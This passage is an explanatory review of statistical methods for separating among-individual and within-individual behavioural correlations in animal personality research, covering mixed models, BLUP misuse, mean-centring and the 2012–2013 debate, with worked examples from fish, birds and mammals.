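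Estimating the residual covariance also requires a boldness score and an aggression score from the same fish on the same occasion. If the biologist tests boldness every Monday and aggression every Thursday, the residuals cannot be paired, and the data contain no direct information about their covariance. The usual solution is to fix the residual covariance at zero. The model then attributes any covariance between Monday's boldness and Thursday's aggression to differences among individuals. That is correct if a fish's state on Monday has passed by Thursday, but if fish stay hungry for a week, the effect of hunger will look like a lasting link between the two behaviours. One of the disputes in 2012 was over how close in time two tests must be to count as a pair.

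Some traits, such as lifetime reproductive success, have only one value per animal. Houslay and Wilson (2017), in *Avoiding the misuse of BLUP in behavioural ecology*, point out that a multivariate model can still estimate the among-individual correlation between such a trait and a repeatedly measured behaviour. Their worked example uses simulated data on wild haggis, an imaginary animal. Each of 80 males is tested four times for boldness and exploration, and scored once for mating success at the end of the season.

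Each male has only one score for mating success, so it cannot vary within an individual. Houslay and Wilson therefore fix both residual correlations involving mating success at zero. The software accepts only positive variances, so they set the residual variance of mating success to 0.00000001 instead of zero. This leaves all the variance in mating success at the among-individual level. The estimated among-individual correlation with mating success is 0.66 for boldness (standard error 0.09) and 0.23 for exploration (standard error 0.14). These correlations refer to the males' success in that one season, because one score per male is not enough to separate lasting ability from luck.

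### What fixed effects remove

Animals often change as they get used to a test, which is why trial order is a common fixed effect. Suppose every fish in the example takes four tests, and boldness and aggression both fall by 1 point from each test to the next. If the biologist leaves trial order out of the model, the shared decline counts as extra day-to-day variation, and the residual correlation rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. The among-individual correlation also changes, from −0.5 to about −0.62, because the model overestimates the chance variation left in each fish's average and so subtracts too much when estimating how much the fish really differ. Including trial order corrects both estimates.

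The choice of other fixed effects depends on the research question. Houslay and Wilson control for body size in the haggis model, but they note that other researchers might prefer not to. If large males are both bolder and more exploratory, controlling for size removes the part of the link between the two behaviours that is due to size. The model then estimates whether bolder males are more exploratory than others of the same size. A researcher interested in all lasting differences, whatever their cause, would leave size out or add it as another response variable.

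The elephant data show how much such a choice can matter. Hertel and Niemelä's model controls for sex and month, and in it males walked shorter distances and had lower turn-angle correlations than females. If half of the elephants were male, leaving sex out of the model would raise the among-individual correlation between these two behaviours from −0.03 to about 0.24. The higher correlation would be a real pattern among the elephants, but it would reflect the difference between the sexes, not a link between the behaviours among individuals of the same sex.

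### Counts and yes/no data

In the equations above, residuals follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes counts, such as the number of attacks in ten minutes, or yes/no data, such as whether a fish left cover. A generalised mixed model keeps the two matrices but applies them to an underlying scale. For counts, this is usually the logarithm of the expected number. A fish with an individual value of 0.7 on that scale attacks about twice as often as an average fish, because e^0.7 is about 2. For yes/no data, the scale is often the logarithm of the odds. If an average fish leaves cover in half of its tests, a fish with an individual value of 1 leaves cover in about 73% of them.

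The correlations then refer to the underlying scale, and they can differ from correlations computed directly from the counts or the yes/no scores. If a fish leaves cover in 70% of tests, its scores of 0 and 1 must have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so researchers cannot estimate a separate residual variance from yes/no data and instead fix it at a conventional value. A yes or no also contains much less information about a fish than a time in seconds, so estimates need more tests or more animals. MCMCglmm, one of the two programs that Houslay and Wilson use for the haggis, fits generalised models and lets the researcher specify a separate distribution for each behaviour.

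### Tests and credible intervals

A likelihood-ratio test assesses whether an among-individual covariance could plausibly be zero. The researcher fits the model twice, once with the covariance free and once with it fixed at zero, and compares how probable the data are under each. The residual covariance stays free in both versions. If the researcher fixed it as well, shared daily states could make the test significant even without a syndrome. If the true covariance is zero, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

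The estimated among-individual correlation between boldness and exploration in the haggis is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.16. The likelihood-ratio test gives a statistic of about 2.5 (P = 0.12), so Houslay and Wilson find no good evidence of a syndrome. They also test whether the two behaviours are correlated with mating success, fixing both correlations at zero in a single test with two degrees of freedom (P < 10⁻⁶). In separate tests, the correlation with mating success is significant for boldness (P < 10⁻⁷) but not for exploration (P = 0.10).

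The same test needs an adjustment when testing whether a variance is zero. Unlike a covariance, a variance cannot be negative, so if its true value is zero, chance can only make the estimate too high. For a single variance, the correct P value is about half the ordinary one.

Bayesian software measures uncertainty with a credible interval. It combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution for the matrices chosen before seeing the data, to generate thousands of plausible pairs of matrices, called draws. The researcher calculates the correlation for each draw and reports a range that contains 95% of the results. For the haggis, 4,000 draws gave an average among-individual correlation of 0.24 and a credible interval from −0.08 to 0.54, consistent with the likelihood-ratio test. The researcher can also calculate an interval for any other quantity that depends on the matrices, including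 repeatability. But every draw of a variance is positive, so an interval for repeatability that excludes zero is not in itself evidence of repeatability.

### When the prior decides the split

With enough data, the choice of prior hardly matters. Récapet, Arrivé and colleagues (2019), in *Antioxidant capacity is repeatable across years*, show what can happen with too few repeated measurements. They took blood from wild collared flycatchers breeding on the Swedish island of Gotland and measured antioxidant capacity and the concentration of reactive oxygen metabolites, a marker of oxidative damage to fats and proteins. The correlation between the two should be negative if birds use up their antioxidants to limit damage, and positive if they raise their defences when damage threatens.

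For birds feeding nestlings, the estimates were as follows:

| Correlation | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Among-individual | 0.24 | −0.27 to 0.62 |
| Within-individual | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| Raw | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.18 |

In preliminary analyses, Récapet and colleagues found that their priors had a considerable influence on the among-individual and within-individual correlations but not on the raw one. They had 646 observations of 527 birds, so at least 408 birds were observed only once. Those single observations helped to estimate the total covariance but not how to split it, so the split depended more on the prior. In addition, the metabolites had a repeatability of only 0.06 in this season, not distinguishable from zero. If birds hardly differ in their long-run averages for one of the markers, there is very little among-individual variance from which to estimate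 a correlation.

These figures do not adequately support the study's conclusion that differences between birds cannot fully explain the positive raw correlation. The study bases this conclusion on a positive correlation within individuals, but the interval for that correlation includes zero and the estimate depends partly on the prior. The raw correlation is much better established. Houslay and Wilson advise researchers to refit a model with several different priors and check that the results change little. If the split between among-individual and within-individual correlations changes with the prior, that is a sign that the data contain too little information about it.

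### Splitting a predictor into two

Before 2013, behavioural ecologists could already separate the levels with a simpler method, within-subject centring, which social scientists had used since the 1960s. *A simple method for distinguishing within- versus between-subject effects using mixed models* (van de Pol and Wright, 2009) recommended it. The method applies to a mixed model with one response and one or more predictors. In some bird species, for example, helpers feed the young of other parents, and a biologist may want to know whether they bring more food to closer relatives. A positive relationship could arise because helpers with more relatives nearby always work harder, or because each helper works harder at nests where the young are closer kin.

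According to van de Pol and Wright, many biologists thought that a mixed model with individual identity as a grouping automatically gave the second, within-individual effect. It does not. Identity accounts for the fact that some helpers always bring more food, but some helpers also have higher average relatedness to the broods they feed. The ordinary slope for relatedness therefore blends the two effects. Centring replaces the predictor with two new ones, the individual's mean and the departure from that mean:

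response = intercept + b_within × (predictor − individual's mean) + b_between × individual's mean + individual value + residual

Each coefficient is a slope, the change in the response per unit of the predictor. To test whether the two slopes differ, the researcher can enter the original predictor alongside the individual's mean. The coefficient for the mean is then the between-individual slope minus the within-individual slope.

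van de Pol and Wright tried the method on four simulated data sets, each with 250 observations:

| True slopes (within, between) | Ordinary slope | Centred: within | Centred: between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 0, 2 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| 2, 0 | 1.01 | 1.83 | −0.05 |
| −1, 1 | −0.21 | −1.12 | 0.93 |

The ordinary model gave nearly the same slope for the first three data sets, although they represent quite different biological situations. In the fourth, the two effects almost cancelled each other out, and the ordinary slope was not significant. Centring recovered the slopes well in all four. It also works with counts and yes/no responses, and any software that fits a mixed model can do it.

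Centring is less suitable when the predictor is a changeable behaviour, because an average over a few tests only roughly estimates an individual's long-run level. In the example with the two matrices, the true slope of aggression on boldness is 6/9 = 0.67 within individuals and −3/4 = −0.75 among them. With four tests per fish, centring gives the correct within-individual slope on average, but its between-individual slope is (−3 + 6/4)/(4 + 9/4) = −0.24, because a quarter of the residual variance and covariance remains in the averages. The multivariate model avoids this error by estimating the variance of the true individual values. It also treats the two behaviours alike, so the biologist does not have to decide which one predicts the other.

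*Collision between biological process and statistical analysis revealed by mean-centering* (2020) notes another limitation of centring, which assumes that an animal responds to the difference from its own average and not to the absolute value. If activity depends on the actual temperature, a fish from a cold stream and one from a warm stream should respond in the same way to water at 15°C, but a centred model treats that water as warm for the first fish and cold for the second.

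### The misuse of BLUPs

The other common shortcut is to fit a separate mixed model to each of two behaviours, such as boldness and exploration, predict each animal's individual value from each model, and correlate the two sets of predictions. Each prediction, called a BLUP (best linear unbiased prediction), is the animal's average deviation from the population mean, pulled towards zero to allow for chance. If repeatability is 0.37, the BLUP of a fish tested four times is 70% of its average deviation. For a fish tested only twice, it is 54%, because chance has a larger effect on an average of fewer tests.

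Houslay and Wilson object that a BLUP is an estimate with a large error, but a correlation test treats it as an exact measurement. The error does not carry over from the first analysis to the second, so confidence intervals can be too narrow and P values too low. The geneticist Jarrod Hadfield and colleagues had given the same warning in 2010. Houslay and Wilson list 34 later studies that still used BLUPs this way to relate personality to hormones, learning, social networks, survival and other traits. Many of these studies acknowledged the problem but used BLUPs anyway. One likely reason is that the popular program lme4 is designed for models with a single response. Another is a mistaken belief that the warning applied only to genetic models.

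In the haggis data, correlating the BLUPs for boldness and exploration gives 0.34, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.52 and a P value of 0.0019, which a researcher would report as a highly significant syndrome. But the joint model, fitted to the same 320 pairs of scores, gives the correlation of 0.27 reported above, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.58 and a P value of 0.12.

Neglected uncertainty explains only part of the difference. Every haggis took four tests, so the pull towards zero is the same for all of them and doesn't change the correlation. The BLUPs therefore have the same correlation as the animals' averages, which still contain part of the within-individual covariance, as the previous section showed. Houslay and Wilson's joint model estimates an among-individual covariance of 0.088 and a residual covariance of 0.326, with both behaviours scaled to a variance of 1. The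 covariance of the averages should then be 0.088 + 0.326/4 = 0.170. Dividing this by the standard deviations of the averages gives 0.34, the same as the correlation between the BLUPs.

So nearly half of the covariance behind the apparent syndrome came from shared changes between tests. If the true among-individual covariance were zero, the BLUPs would still have an expected correlation of about 0.16, and a study with a thousand haggis would almost certainly find it significant. The problem is smaller when the residual covariance is close to zero. If, in addition, all the animals have taken the same number of tests, BLUPs understate the correlation but do not produce extra false positives. This may be why Houslay and Wilson expect the broad conclusions of many papers to hold, even though they advise against taking the published P values at face value.

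They accept the use of BLUPs to identify the boldest animals, choose individuals for an experiment or illustrate a result in a graph. But for a question about the population, such as whether bolder animals are generally more exploratory, they recommend putting all the measurements into one multivariate model and testing the covariance there.

Houslay and Wilson give similar advice about principal component analysis, which condenses many behaviours into a few combined scores. They suggest estimating the among-individual covariance matrix first and then finding its principal components. Researchers often apply the analysis to the raw measurements instead and then calculate the repeatability of the scores. But the main component of the raw data mixes among-individual and within-individual variation, so it may largely describe how animals change from day to day.

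The joint model needs a lot of data, and the amount grows quickly with the number of behaviours. Each matrix has three numbers to estimate for two behaviours, six for three and 55 for ten. If the software cannot find a stable solution, or the intervals are too wide to be useful, Houslay and Wilson think the study probably cannot answer the question, and they do not see this as a reason to return to BLUPs. In that case they would sometimes prefer a researcher to report the raw correlation and state the assumption that it resembles the among-individual one.

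## The dispute over whether the separation is feasible, 2012 to 2013

Multivariate mixed models need repeated measurements of two behaviours on many animals, and some behavioural ecologists doubted that they could collect such data. Garamszegi and Herczeg (2012), in *Behavioural syndromes, syndrome deviation and the within- and between-individual components*, replied the same year to the commentary by Dingemanse, Dochtermann and Nakagawa. They accepted that a researcher who measures each behaviour only once may mistake a within-individual correlation for an among-individual one. But they thought it impractical to separate the two with mixed models, because animals may differ in their within-individual correlations, researchers can rarely measure two behaviours at the same moment, and realistic samples are too small.

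### Animals that differ in their within-individual correlations

Dingemanse and colleagues had adapted their formula from a statistics textbook by Snijders and Bosker, who assume that the correlation within groups is the same in every group. Garamszegi and Herczeg considered this unjustified for animals. Hunger might make one fish bolder and more aggressive but another only bolder. If such differences are heritable, natural selection can act on them, so Garamszegi and Herczeg also objected to treating the within-individual correlation as a nuisance.

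Measuring these differences requires a random-slope model, which gives each animal its own slope for one behaviour against the other. Such models need a lot of data. The simulations in *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms* suggest using at least 40 individuals and 1,000 total measurements to estimate how individuals differ in their averages and slopes.

But the among-individual correlation can be estimated without knowing each animal's slope. The raw covariance is the among-individual covariance plus the average of the animals' within-individual covariances, whether or not these are equal. In the earlier example with two matrices, the among-individual covariance was −3 and the within-individual covariance was 6. Suppose the 6 is the average of 9.6 in half the fish and 2.4 in the other half (within-individual correlations of 0.8 and 0.2). The raw covariance is still 3, and the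 covariance between boldness on one day and aggression on another is still −3. A model with a single residual matrix would miss the difference between the two groups, and its standard errors might be somewhat wrong, but it would still estimate the among-individual covariance correctly.

In 2013, the biologist Jon Brommer added that if animals respond differently to a known factor, such as temperature, researchers should include that response in the model. Repeatability then depends on the conditions. Suppose the fish's individual values for boldness have a variance of 4 at the average temperature, and their slopes against temperature have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to those values. Three degrees above the average, the variance among individuals is 4 + 3² × 1 = 13. With a residual variance of 9, repeatability rises from 0.31 to 0.59.

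### Two behaviours at two moments

An animal cannot explore a new place, fight an intruder and escape from a predator at the same time, so researchers usually test such behaviours separately. In the studies that Garamszegi and Herczeg had reviewed with Markó, tests could be up to several months apart. Even a short gap may matter, because some behaviours change from one moment to the next, as singing does in male collared flycatchers. A morning boldness score and an afternoon aggression score may therefore reflect different states of the same animal.

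A short gap between tests also creates a problem, because a fish that has just faced a model predator may still be stressed when it meets a rival. Garamszegi and Herczeg concluded that the gap must be long enough for the animal to recover but very short so that both tests measure it in the same state, which is difficult if not impossible to achieve.

Brommer replied that researchers can estimate an among-individual correlation from tests done at different times, as long as they repeat both tests. A change in an animal's state between the tests affects the residual covariance. Suppose this covariance is 6 when a biologist runs both tests at once but 2 when the tests are four hours apart, and the among-individual covariance is −3 in both cases. The raw covariance then falls from 3 to −1, and the raw correlation from 0.17 to −0.06. The gap is therefore a greater problem for researchers who rely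 on the raw correlation, because its value and even its sign can depend on the timing of the tests. A long gap helps researchers estimate the among-individual correlation, since a passing state is less likely to affect both tests.

Stress carried over from one test to the next is a more serious problem, and repeating the tests does not always solve it. Suppose fish do not otherwise differ in aggression, but those that behave more boldly towards the model predator become more tired, so that each extra point of boldness lowers their aggression in the next test by half a point. The boldest fish will then seem less aggressive every time. If their long-run boldness has a variance of 4, the estimated among-individual covariance will be −0.5 × 4 = −2, however many times the biologist repeats the pair of tests. Leaving enough time for recovery between tests solves the problem.

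In *Integrating Personality Research and Animal Contest Theory*, Wilson, de Boer and colleagues (2011) had already correlated behaviours across separate tests. They tested 29 male green swordtails, a small aquarium fish, first against live opponents and later against a mirror. Each fish took about four tests of each kind, at least 48 hours apart to limit the effects of earlier fights. Dingemanse and colleagues had cited the study as an example of the method, but Garamszegi and Herczeg objected that it had estimated within-individual correlations only between different measures of aggression from the same trial. That is a fair objection to using the study as a model for research on syndromes, but it does not affect the among-individual correlations between the two kinds of test.

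Wilson and colleagues found that males that displayed to the mirror for longer also attacked live opponents more often (correlation 0.69, standard error 0.22). But males that attacked the mirror more often did not attack live opponents more often (−0.04, standard error 0.39). Only two of the 18 correlations between a behaviour in the mirror test and one in the fights were significant. One of these was 1.25, an impossible value that arose because the researchers had not restricted correlations to between −1 and 1. So the timing of the tests did not prevent them from estimating these correlations, but with 29 fish most of the estimates were very imprecise.

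### The simulation of 2012

Garamszegi and Herczeg used a simulation to support their objection about sample size. They gave each simulated animal a true average for each of two behaviours, then generated repeated scores around those averages. They set the among-individual correlation to 0.5 and the within-individual correlation to 0.1, then swapped them, then set both to 0.3. With a repeatability of 0.5, the raw correlation is 0.3 in all three cases. They also tried repeatabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. They simulated samples of 30 or 300 individuals with 3 or 30 tests each, and ran each setting 1,000 times.

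They considered a sample of 30 individuals with three tests each realistic. With that sample, the estimates of the among-individual correlation largely overlapped with those of the raw correlation. With 300 individuals and three tests each, the estimates varied less but still approximated the true value poorly. The simulation recovered the true correlations with small errors only when there were 300 individuals with 30 tests each, or 9,000 measurements of each behaviour. They concluded that with the samples behavioural ecologists usually have, it is "almost impossible to obtain considerable improvement from mixed models" over methods based on raw correlations.

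However, they used within-subject centring rather than a joint model of the two behaviours. They made one behaviour the predictor and the other the response, then converted the slopes into correlations. They also correlated BLUPs and got very similar results. As the previous section explained, both methods leave part of the within-individual covariance in the among-individual estimate. When every animal takes the same number of tests, both in effect estimate the correlation between the animals' averages.

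With a repeatability of 0.5 and three tests, that correlation is (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5/3)/(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.40 when the among-individual correlation is 0.5 and the within-individual correlation is 0.1. It is 0.20 when the among-individual correlation is 0.1 and the within-individual correlation is 0.5. The table shows the values these methods would approach as the number of animals grew without limit.

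| Repeatability | True among-individual | True within-individual | Raw | Averages of 3 tests | Averages of 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

This explains why adding individuals did not help. With 300 animals, three tests and a repeatability of 0.5, about 95% of the estimates should fall between 0.30 and 0.49, just below the true value of 0.5. A joint model's estimates would centre on 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.06 by a standard large-sample approximation. Their range would be about 0.38 to 0.62, which includes the true value and excludes the raw correlation of 0.3. The estimator therefore caused the failure with 300 animals.

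With 30 animals, the main problem is the small sample. If the true among-individual correlation were 0.5, a joint model would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.20, so most estimates would fall between 0.1 and 0.9. The model could not reliably distinguish that correlation from a raw correlation of 0.3. With a repeatability of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.43, and the estimate would be nearly worthless. Garamszegi and Herczeg were right on this point, and a better method would not have changed their conclusion.

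The simulation was also a hard test because the two correlations always had the same sign, and larger differences are easier to detect. *The behaviour–performance continuum* includes a laboratory study by Agnani and Careau in which 51 white-footed mice, with about three measurements of each trait per mouse, were enough to show that the two correlations had opposite signs. The correlation between sprint speed and voluntary wheel running was −0.52 among individuals (standard error 0.15) and 0.34 within them (standard error 0.09). The faster mice ran less on the wheel, but a mouse tended to run more than usual on the wheel when it sprinted faster than usual.

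### What the individual gambit assumes

Brommer coined the term "individual gambit" for this reliance on the raw correlation. Garamszegi and Herczeg were willing to accept the gambit until someone found a convincing way to separate the among-individual and within-individual correlations. Brommer pointed out that quantitative genetics already provided a well-established statistical basis for doing so.

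The gambit is safest when residuals are uncorrelated, the usual starting assumption in statistics. The raw correlation then has the right sign but is too weak, as in the earlier case of dilution, so a nonzero raw correlation is still evidence of a syndrome.

If residuals are correlated, the gambit can fail, especially for behaviours with low repeatability. Suppose two behaviours each have a repeatability of 0.37 and their among-individual correlation is 0.3. A within-individual correlation of −0.18 is enough to reduce the raw correlation to zero, and a stronger negative one reverses its sign. If both repeatabilities were 0.8, no within-individual correlation could reverse the sign. Brommer was particularly concerned that good conditions could hide a trade-off in this way.

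Garamszegi and Herczeg did have some evidence for the gambit. In their meta-analysis with Markó, raw correlations were stronger for more repeatable behaviours, which they took as some justification for neglecting the within-individual part. Brommer agreed that this result was consistent with uncorrelated residuals. But it is also consistent with correlated ones. If both behaviours have repeatability R, the formula becomes:

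r_raw = r_within + R × (r_among − r_within)

The raw correlation therefore increases with repeatability whenever the among-individual correlation is higher than the within-individual one. If they are 0.5 and 0.2, the raw correlation rises from 0.26 at a repeatability of 0.2 to 0.44 at 0.8. At the lower repeatability, the within-individual correlation contributes 0.16 of the 0.26. To support the gambit, the meta-analysis would also have to show that the raw correlation approaches zero as repeatability does.

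No one had tested the gambit directly. Brommer did not claim that it usually fails, but wanted researchers to test it by collecting repeated measurements. Garamszegi and Herczeg also called for more studies of how far within-individual correlations distort raw correlations.

### What a residual correlation means

In 2012, both sides used the term "within-individual correlation" for the correlation that the model estimates from residuals, and both gave it a biological meaning. Dingemanse and colleagues attributed it to changes in an animal's state, such as hunger. Garamszegi and Herczeg regarded it as a possible form of plasticity. Brommer objected to the term because it suggests that the animal is adjusting its behaviour, whereas a residual is only the part of a score that the model does not explain.

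The distinction matters because a residual correlation depends on what the researcher has measured. In the earlier example, the residual variances were 9 for boldness and 16 for aggression, and the covariance of 6 gave a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the water temperature varies from day to day in the same way for all the fish, and a rise of one standard deviation increases boldness by 2 points and aggression by 3. Temperature then contributes 4 to the variance of boldness, 9 to the variance of aggression and 2 × 3 = 6 to their covariance. If the biologist adds temperature to the model as a fixed effect, the residual variances fall to 5 and 7 and the residual correlation falls to zero, while the among-individual correlation stays at −0.5. A biologist who had not measured temperature would report a within-individual correlation of 0.5 from the same behaviour.

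Brommer therefore reserved "plasticity" for a response to a factor that the model includes. If researchers suspect that temperature or food supply affects both behaviours, they should measure it and test its effect. Covariance from unmeasured factors remains in the residuals if those factors change between an animal's tests.

A residual correlation can also come from measurement error. An observer who has just seen a fish rush out of cover may be more likely to count its next ambiguous movement as an attack. The two scores then share an error even if the fish's actual boldness and aggression are unrelated. Brommer considered this a clear risk in tests that rely on subjective judgement. Researchers can check for this by having different people score the two behaviours without seeing each other's results.

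The model gives the same residual correlation whether the cause is hunger, temperature or a biased observer. Dingemanse and colleagues had good reason to expect biological causes, since animals' states do change, but a non-zero estimate alone is not evidence of a biological cause. Brommer noted that there were still few estimates to show whether residual correlations were usually large. Soon afterwards, Brommer, Karell and colleagues (2014) reported large residual correlations in wild female tawny owls in *Residual correlations, and not individual properties, determine a nest defense boldness syndrome*.

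The cause of the within-individual covariance often does not matter when estimating the among-individual correlation. A joint model can separate covariance produced by hunger or observer error from lasting differences between animals if the hunger or error is independent between test days. But errors that recur for the same animals, such as those from an observer's fixed opinion of a particular fish, will look like lasting differences.

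### How many animals and how many tests

Garamszegi and Herczeg recommended starting with a pilot study, in which researchers test a modest number of animals repeatedly to estimate repeatability and the within-individual correlation. If repeatability is high or the within-individual correlation is low, researchers should test more animals in the main study instead of repeating the tests. Otherwise, they should test each animal several times.

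A pilot study can provide useful information about the within-individual correlation because each extra test of an animal adds more. Testing 15 fish five times each would give a standard error of about 0.13 if the true correlation were zero. That would be enough to rule out a strong within-individual correlation, but not one of −0.18, which could cancel out a syndrome in the example above.

If a pilot study is not feasible, they suggested establishing that both behaviours are repeatable, averaging each animal's scores, and assuming that the correlation between the averages reflects the among-individual correlation. They considered this the best available substitute if the behaviours are repeatable or the within-individual correlation is negligible. But repeatability alone does not ensure that the two correlations are close. In the simulation with a repeatability of 0.2 and a true among-individual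 correlation of 0.1, the correlation between averages of three tests was 0.33.

Garamszegi and Herczeg also warned that testing more individuals fewer times would only produce biased estimates, even with mixed models. Centring and BLUPs do give biased estimates under this design, but a joint model does not. The table gives approximate standard errors for a joint model when the among-individual correlation is 0.5 and the within-individual correlation is 0.1.

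| Individuals | Tests each | Standard error at repeatability 0.2 | Standard error at repeatability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The last three designs all require 900 tests of each behaviour. At a repeatability of 0.5, testing 300 animals three times is much better than testing 30 animals 30 times. At 0.2, testing 90 animals ten times is about as good as testing 300 animals three times. Thirty animals are too few for a precise estimate at either repeatability, because the standard error would be about 0.14 even if their long-run averages were known perfectly.

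Brommer gave no minimum sample size but advised researchers to plan for repeated measurements of both behaviours and to separate among-individual from within-individual correlations whenever possible. Wilson and colleagues had used simulations to choose four tests per fish, which they calculated would give a 70% chance of detecting a repeatability of 0.2 and a 99% chance of detecting one above 0.35. But a sample large enough to show that fish differ in each behaviour may be too small to show how those differences are correlated, and the correlations between their two kinds of test did have large standard errors.

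For many wild species, researchers cannot easily test more animals. Most of the tracking studies cited by Hertel and Niemelä followed only 25 to 50 individuals, because tags are expensive and some species are hard to catch. Repeated tests can also make a sample less representative. In *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations*, Garamszegi, Markó, Herczeg and colleagues (2015) tested male collared flycatchers for their reactions to a new object, a rival and an approaching human, one after another in the same session. They retested about half of the males in five of the breeding seasons. To recognise a male later, they had to catch and mark it, and shy males were harder to catch. The birds with repeated measurements were therefore probably bolder than the population as a whole.

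## What repeated measurements of animals showed, 2011 to 2023

The 2011 green swordtail study showed that researchers could separate the two correlations in practice, but its 29 fish were too few for precise estimates. Later studies extended the method to other species and to animals in the wild. Garamszegi and Herczeg, who had called the separation impractical in 2012, attempted it with five colleagues in one of these later studies.

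### Eight seasons of collared flycatchers

Garamszegi and colleagues tested male collared flycatchers near Budapest in eight breeding seasons between 2007 and 2015. They chose males that had just returned from their wintering grounds and were courting at a nest box, and gave each one three tests in a row. For novelty avoidance, they placed a caged female on the box and timed how long the male took to land at the entrance. They then attached a sheet of paper with coloured drawings to the box, timed the male again, and used the extra delay as its score. For aggression, they timed how long the male took to attack a caged rival. For risk-taking, an observer walked towards the male and recorded how close they could get before it stopped coming back.

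The table shows the raw correlations averaged over the eight seasons. A positive correlation means males that were bold in one test tended to be bold in the other.

| Pair of behaviours | Males | Average raw correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty avoidance and aggression | 264 | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.36) |
| Novelty avoidance and risk-taking | 255 | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.28) |
| Aggression and risk-taking | 307 | 0.32 (0.21 to 0.42) |

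The correlation between novelty avoidance and aggression varied from year to year more than expected by chance (P = 0.026). It was positive in some seasons but significantly negative in 2011, so a study of that year alone would have found the opposite of the usual pattern. The other two correlations showed no such variation.

For the five seasons with retests, the researchers fitted a mixed model to each pair of behaviours. Each retested male had taken the tests two to six times, but each season had only 16 to 28 such birds. In 2011, the estimated repeatability was 0.05 for novelty avoidance and 0.04 for aggression. These values give the among-individual correlation a weight of 0.04 in the raw correlation and the within-individual correlation a weight of 0.96. The negative correlation of 2011 therefore came almost entirely from changes within individuals, and the researchers found a strong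 within-individual component that year. But with 16 birds, the repeatabilities could plausibly have been as high as 0.48 and 0.22, which would raise the among-individual weight to 0.32.

Aggression and risk-taking were the best candidates for a syndrome. Their among-individual correlation was stronger and more consistent than those of the other pairs (P = 0.007). But low repeatability limits how much even a perfect among-individual correlation can contribute to the raw correlation. The last column of the next table gives that limit, √(R₁R₂), for each season.

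| Season | Repeatability of aggression | Repeatability of risk-taking | Largest possible among-individual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 2011 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 2013 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 2014 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 2015 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The average limit is about 0.23, which is below the average raw correlation of 0.32. Unless the study underestimated repeatability, momentary changes must have contributed to the raw correlation even for this pair. The study may have underestimated it, since the intervals are wide. For example, the estimate of 0.11 for risk-taking in 2015 has an interval from 0.01 to 0.40.

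To check their estimates, the researchers recombined the two parts with the formula and compared the results with the raw correlations from all the males, including those they had never caught. The 15 pairs of values agreed well, with a correlation of 0.76. This is weaker support than it seems, because the raw correlation depends only on the sum of the two parts. If the model attributes too much covariance to differences between birds and too little to changes within them, the sum can still be right. The Swedish flycatcher data on antioxidants had the same weakness.

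It is also unclear how long the differences between males lasted. About 20 males took the tests in more than one year, and their repeatability between years was 0.02 for novelty avoidance, 0.06 for aggression and 0.12 for risk-taking. The study treats the value for risk-taking as distinguishable from zero because its interval runs from 0.01 to 0.45, but a Bayesian interval for repeatability excludes zero even if there are no lasting differences. The among-individual correlations in this study therefore describe males' behavioural tendencies during one courtship season, and those tendencies may not last until the next.

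Garamszegi and colleagues also looked for reasons the correlation between novelty avoidance and aggression changed from year to year. It was more positive in years with a larger share of young males (a correlation of 0.66, interval 0.08 to 0.86). When they put age structure, temperature and competition for nest boxes into one model, competition also had a positive effect. That model estimates three effects from only eight yearly correlations, so one unusual season could have produced the result. The researchers present this part of the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

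### Fast and slow decisions in great tits

The doctoral thesis *Adaptive causes of among-individual differences in behaviour from theory to data* (Moiron Cacharron, 2018) tested a link that theory predicts both among and within individuals, whereas the behaviours in the flycatcher study might or might not have been linked. An animal that decides quickly has less time to gather information, so fast decisions should be less accurate. Individuals that tend to decide quickly should therefore be less accurate than those that tend to decide slowly, and any one individual should be less accurate when it decides quickly.

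The experiment used 31 wild-caught great tits. Each bird went without food for 14 hours overnight and then entered a room with two feeders, one holding half a mealworm and the other holding two. In 16 training trials, the bird encountered one feeder at a time and could learn which was better. It then made six choices between the two, with lids hiding the food. The birds chose the better feeder in 117 of 186 choices (63%). Repeatability was 0.67 for decision time and 0.23 for accuracy.

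The analysis used within-subject centring, with decision time as the predictor and accuracy as the response. The slopes are the change in the log-odds of a correct choice for each one-unit increase in log decision time.

| Comparison | Slope | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Among individuals | 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.81 |
| Within individuals | −0.09 | −0.44 to 0.26 |
| Without separating the levels | 0.19 | −0.05 to 0.43 |

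A bird that took twice as long on average as another had about 1.4 times the odds of choosing correctly. But when a bird took longer than was usual for it, its choice was no more likely to be right. The among-bird and within-bird slopes differed by 0.58 (interval from 0.13 to 1.05), which is reasonable evidence that the two relationships were different. An analysis that did not separate them would have found no clear trade-off between speed and accuracy.

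Centring is less of a problem here than in the 2012 simulation. Decision time was highly repeatable and each bird made six choices, so about 92% of the variance in the birds' average times came from differences between birds. A bivariate model also confirmed the among-individual result.

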